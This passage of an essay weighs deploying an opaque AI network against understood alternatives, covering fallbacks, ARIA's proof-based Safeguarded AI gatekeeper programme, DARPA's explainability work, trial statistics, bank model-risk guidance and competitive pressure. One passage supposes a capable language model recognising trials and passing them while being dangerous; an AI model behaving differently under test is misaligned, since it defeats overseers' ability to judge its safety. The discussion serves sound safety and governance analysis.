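The rule works badly when both programs have the same fault. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists shared data, assumptions and methods as reasons why several models may go wrong at once. A fallback can also become outdated. If the specialists who wrote the infection rules leave and nobody updates the rules for five years, the hospital's second program will be a poor alternative. The hospital would be sensible to switch the network off for a day now and then and see how well the staff manage. The Office of the Comptroller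 of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has told its examiners that a bank may test how it would suspend its more consequential AI systems and carry on without them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

### Funding the understood rival as a hedge

A funder can back the network and still spend something on an understood alternative, in case the network turns out to be unsafe or stops improving. This hedge makes sense if nobody could build the alternative quickly when needed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hospital will have to withdraw the network, and that having no replacement would mean a loss of 100. A hedge that prevented the whole loss would then be worth up to 10.

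Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million from ARIA, comes close to being a hedge for AI as a whole. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an early description of the programme, justified it on the grounds that existing methods couldn't be relied on to make advanced AI safe and that very little research had gone into methods that provide quantitative guarantees. Ammann explains in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to help persuade people that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

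The programme doesn't try to make neural networks readable. An AI system may write a piece of software in a way nobody can follow, as long as it also writes a proof that the software does what people specified. A small program that people do understand then checks the proof. The AI can also look for other kinds of evidence that are hard to find but much easier to check. For a controller that keeps a power grid stable, this might be a Lyapunov function, a number V calculated from the state of the grid. Roughly speaking, V is lowest when the grid is at its stable point, and everywhere else it has to satisfy

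V(next state) < V(current state).

For a marble rolling in a bowl, V could be its total energy, which depends on its height and speed. The marble may climb the far side, but friction keeps reducing its energy until it rests at the bottom. If V always falls, the grid always moves towards stability, no matter how the AI found V.

DARPA's HACMS project had already shown that software with proofs of this sort can be much more secure. But a proof covers only what is in the specification. A firewall with a perfect proof won't stop an attack through a route the specification left out. Ammann accepts that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme aims to help people check them.

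ARIA changed its plans as commercial AI improved. It moved the £18 million for machine learning into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned funding round for uses such as energy networks and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. In December 2026 ARIA was still taking proposals from teams that build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks what they build. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

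A hedge can therefore lose part of its purpose when the approach it insures against improves quickly. Dalrymple answers that better AI makes the remaining tools more useful, because it can produce proofs that would have taken people far too long. This is plausible, but Dalrymple designed the programme, and the projects that would test the claim are still running.

### Explaining the opaque winner

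Researchers can also keep the network as it is and try to find out how it works. The hospital keeps the network's accuracy and pays only for the research. This helps with safety if the explanations describe the network accurately and somebody can act on them.

Dave Gunning, who had once taken a chance on Daphne Koller's probabilistic methods, created DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built programs that could explain their output to users such as intelligence analysts and the operators of autonomous vehicles. Some teams designed more readable models, some changed deep networks so that they learned features people could recognise, and some fitted a simple model to the behaviour of an opaque one.

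The programme started by assuming that the best-performing methods were the hardest to explain. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, who took over from Gunning as manager, gives an example where explanation improved performance. A group at Berkeley used a method for explaining image classifiers to check whether the evidence behind each answer resembled the evidence the classifier had learned from. When it didn't, the method could correct the answer. Accuracy rose modestly, from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on pictures of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft.

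The teams also ran studies with about 12,700 people. Turek reports that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, but they could also overload people. These findings look more encouraging than those from the apartment-price experiments, where people who could see the model's workings were worse at catching its large mistakes. But the slides don't give the figures behind their conclusions, so it is hard to tell how often explanations helped or by how much. DARPA had meant to compare the teams on common problems, but it let them choose different ones, which produced a wider range of results and no clear winner.

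In another study, radiologists saw examples chosen to teach them how a program recognised a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the program's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. This could be good or bad for safety. A radiologist who can predict the program's answer can be ready for its mistakes, but only if she can tell that they are mistakes.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* reports that many of the reinforcement learning agents studied seemed to perform well but broke down easily and were hard to explain. A manager would want to know that before paying for a larger version, so this kind of research can be useful even when it fails to explain anything. But she shouldn't approve a program today because somebody expects to explain it later.

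### Putting the burden of proof on the opaque method

The strictest rule is to keep the network away from patients until its supporters have shown that its rate of rare failures is low enough. In the example this means ruling out a rate of 4 per 100,000 or more. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence this has to be no more than 0.05, so

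n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r,

which comes to about 75,000 trials without a single rare failure. A hospital that sees 20 such patients a day would need ten years.

A good network could easily fail this test. If its true rate were 1 per 100,000, a quarter of the break-even rate, it would still have a 53 percent chance of at least one rare failure in the 75,000 trials. The manager could instead plan for about 119,000 trials and allow one failure. The network would then pass about two times in three, but the test would take longer.

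The 75,000 trials also have to be representative, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. Suppose the hospital later buys a new blood analyser for 1 percent of its patients, and the network fails on one in a hundred of them. The overall rate is then

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 10 per 100,000, even if the network never fails on anyone else. The trials included no patients like these, so adding another 75,000 of the old kind would make no difference. Retraining causes trouble too. It produces a program that nobody has tested, and strictly speaking the count goes back to zero.

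The calculation fails for a system that behaves differently when it is under test. The infection network presumably can't tell a trial from ordinary work, but a capable language model might. If a safe model would pass every trial, and a dangerous one would recognise the trials and pass them too, then no number of passes changes the odds that the model is safe. The manager would need other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in real use, an examination of its internal workings, or a proof about the software it writes. Dalrymple similarly argues that a program can pass a set of tests without being correct, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

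### What US banks have to show

Banks are a good place to look for a working burden of proof, because they have used statistical models for decades and supervisors have had guidance on those models since 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance with a version mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Under Federal Reserve guidance, a bank normally validates a model before first using it. In an urgent case the bank can start earlier, but it should then tell people about the model's limits and perhaps restrict its use. The Federal Reserve also expects "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get the model changed. The influence matters because a hospital statistician who finds a fault in a neural network can't protect anybody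 without the power to delay its launch.

Banks don't have to understand why a model works. The agencies say that studying a model's theory may be important in some cases, but measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models may be more practical in others. The guidance is also much weaker than a strict burden of proof, because supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-moving.

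The OCC filled part of that gap in November with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) suggests controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, whatever the technology. A simple rule-based agent that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Examiners may also consider whether a bank monitors rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. But as Morrison Foerster notes, this framework creates no new requirements either, so the two documents set no legal burden of proof for opaque AI.

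### The case against waiting

During the network's 75,000 trials, doctors still use the rules, which make 3,000 more ordinary mistakes on those patients than the network would. If one in a thousand of these mistakes is fatal, three people die because of the delay. Their deaths are harder to imagine than the rare failures of an untried network. They look like other hospital deaths, and nobody will trace them to a research manager's caution.

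Whether she should wait depends on how high she thinks the network's rate of rare failures might be. Suppose it is either 1 or 10 per 100,000 patients. Over 75,000 patients, using the network straight away would on balance save about 2.25 lives if the rate is 1 and lose about 4.5 if it is 10. If failures would be noticed as quickly in use as in a trial, she should wait only if she thinks the chance that the rate is 10 is more than one in three. She might also let half the wards use the network, which would halve the lives lost by waiting and let her compare wards with and without it.

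Bank regulation may be moving in this direction. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the 2011 guidance was about the risk of using bad models, while its replacement also recognises the risk of not using models. The agencies write that banks need models to stay competitive, which is a commercial reason rather than one about saving lives.

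The argument for immediate use is weaker when a failure could be much larger than any seen so far, or when nobody could reverse it. A hospital can go back to its rules after one death. But if a single failure could affect every hospital using the network on the same day, 1,000 is far too low a value for the harm, and the break-even rate falls in proportion.

Critics of caution also argue that readable programs can make people feel safe when they aren't. The example assumed that the rules never fail in a rare and terrible way, but MYCIN's advice on cholera shows that they can. If the infection rules have 3 such failures per 100,000 decisions, the network breaks even at 7 such failures instead of 4.

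Investors also overestimated what expert systems could do, even though people could follow each answer. Richbourg's *Deep Learning* (2018), a history written for the American military, reports that forecasters in 1985 expected a market worth $80 million in 1983 to reach $50 billion to $120 billion by 2000.

A burden of proof should therefore apply to the rules as well, though it may be easier to meet. Specialists can read the rules to look for missing cases, which nobody can do with the network, but this helps only if they actually do it. The bank agencies recommend comparing a model's results with outcomes when it relies heavily on expert judgement, and a hospital could check its rules the same way.

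### When a competitor won't wait

A hospital can decide to wait without losing its patients to the hospital down the road. Companies that sell AI may not be so lucky. Imagine two of them, A and B, each making a profit of 10. A company that uses an opaque method when its rival doesn't will take 4 of the rival's profit. Each company that uses the method also costs both of them 2 on average, because accidents lead to lawsuits and public distrust of the whole industry. Their profits are then:

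| | B forgoes the method | B uses the method |
|---|---|---|
| A forgoes the method | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| A uses the method | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

If B forgoes the method, A makes 12 by using it and 10 by forgoing it. If B uses it, A makes 6 by using it and 4 by forgoing it. A is better off using it either way, and the same is true for B, so both use it and make 6 each when they could have made 10 each by forgoing it. This happens even if both boards fully understand the danger. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, and counting that harm would make the result worse.

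A promise wouldn't change much, since each company would gain 2 by breaking it. A fine or legal liability of more than 2 would make both companies forgo the method. The companies would also need a way to tell whether a rival was cheating, and proposals for AI companies to disclose their designs could help.

Some decision rules let a company keep selling the opaque method while it pays for research into explanations, funds an understood alternative or keeps a fallback. A rich company can afford these without anyone's agreement. A strict margin or a burden of proof needs an agreement or a law, because the company has to hold back a product that its competitor may already be selling.

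An agreement of that kind may be hard to get. Safeguarded AI's founders had hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should work only through gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks this is less likely to come in time, and the programme has turned to making society more resilient, for instance by securing critical software, which a country can do without international agreement. ARIA had also thought that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, but it now considers this false.

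The table rests on the assumption that the method does more harm than good. If the infection network has only one rare failure per 100,000 decisions, two companies that agree to hold it back are keeping a better product from patients, much as a cartel would. A law requiring both companies to run the same trials on their readable and opaque programs would carry less of this risk than a ban on methods nobody can explain.
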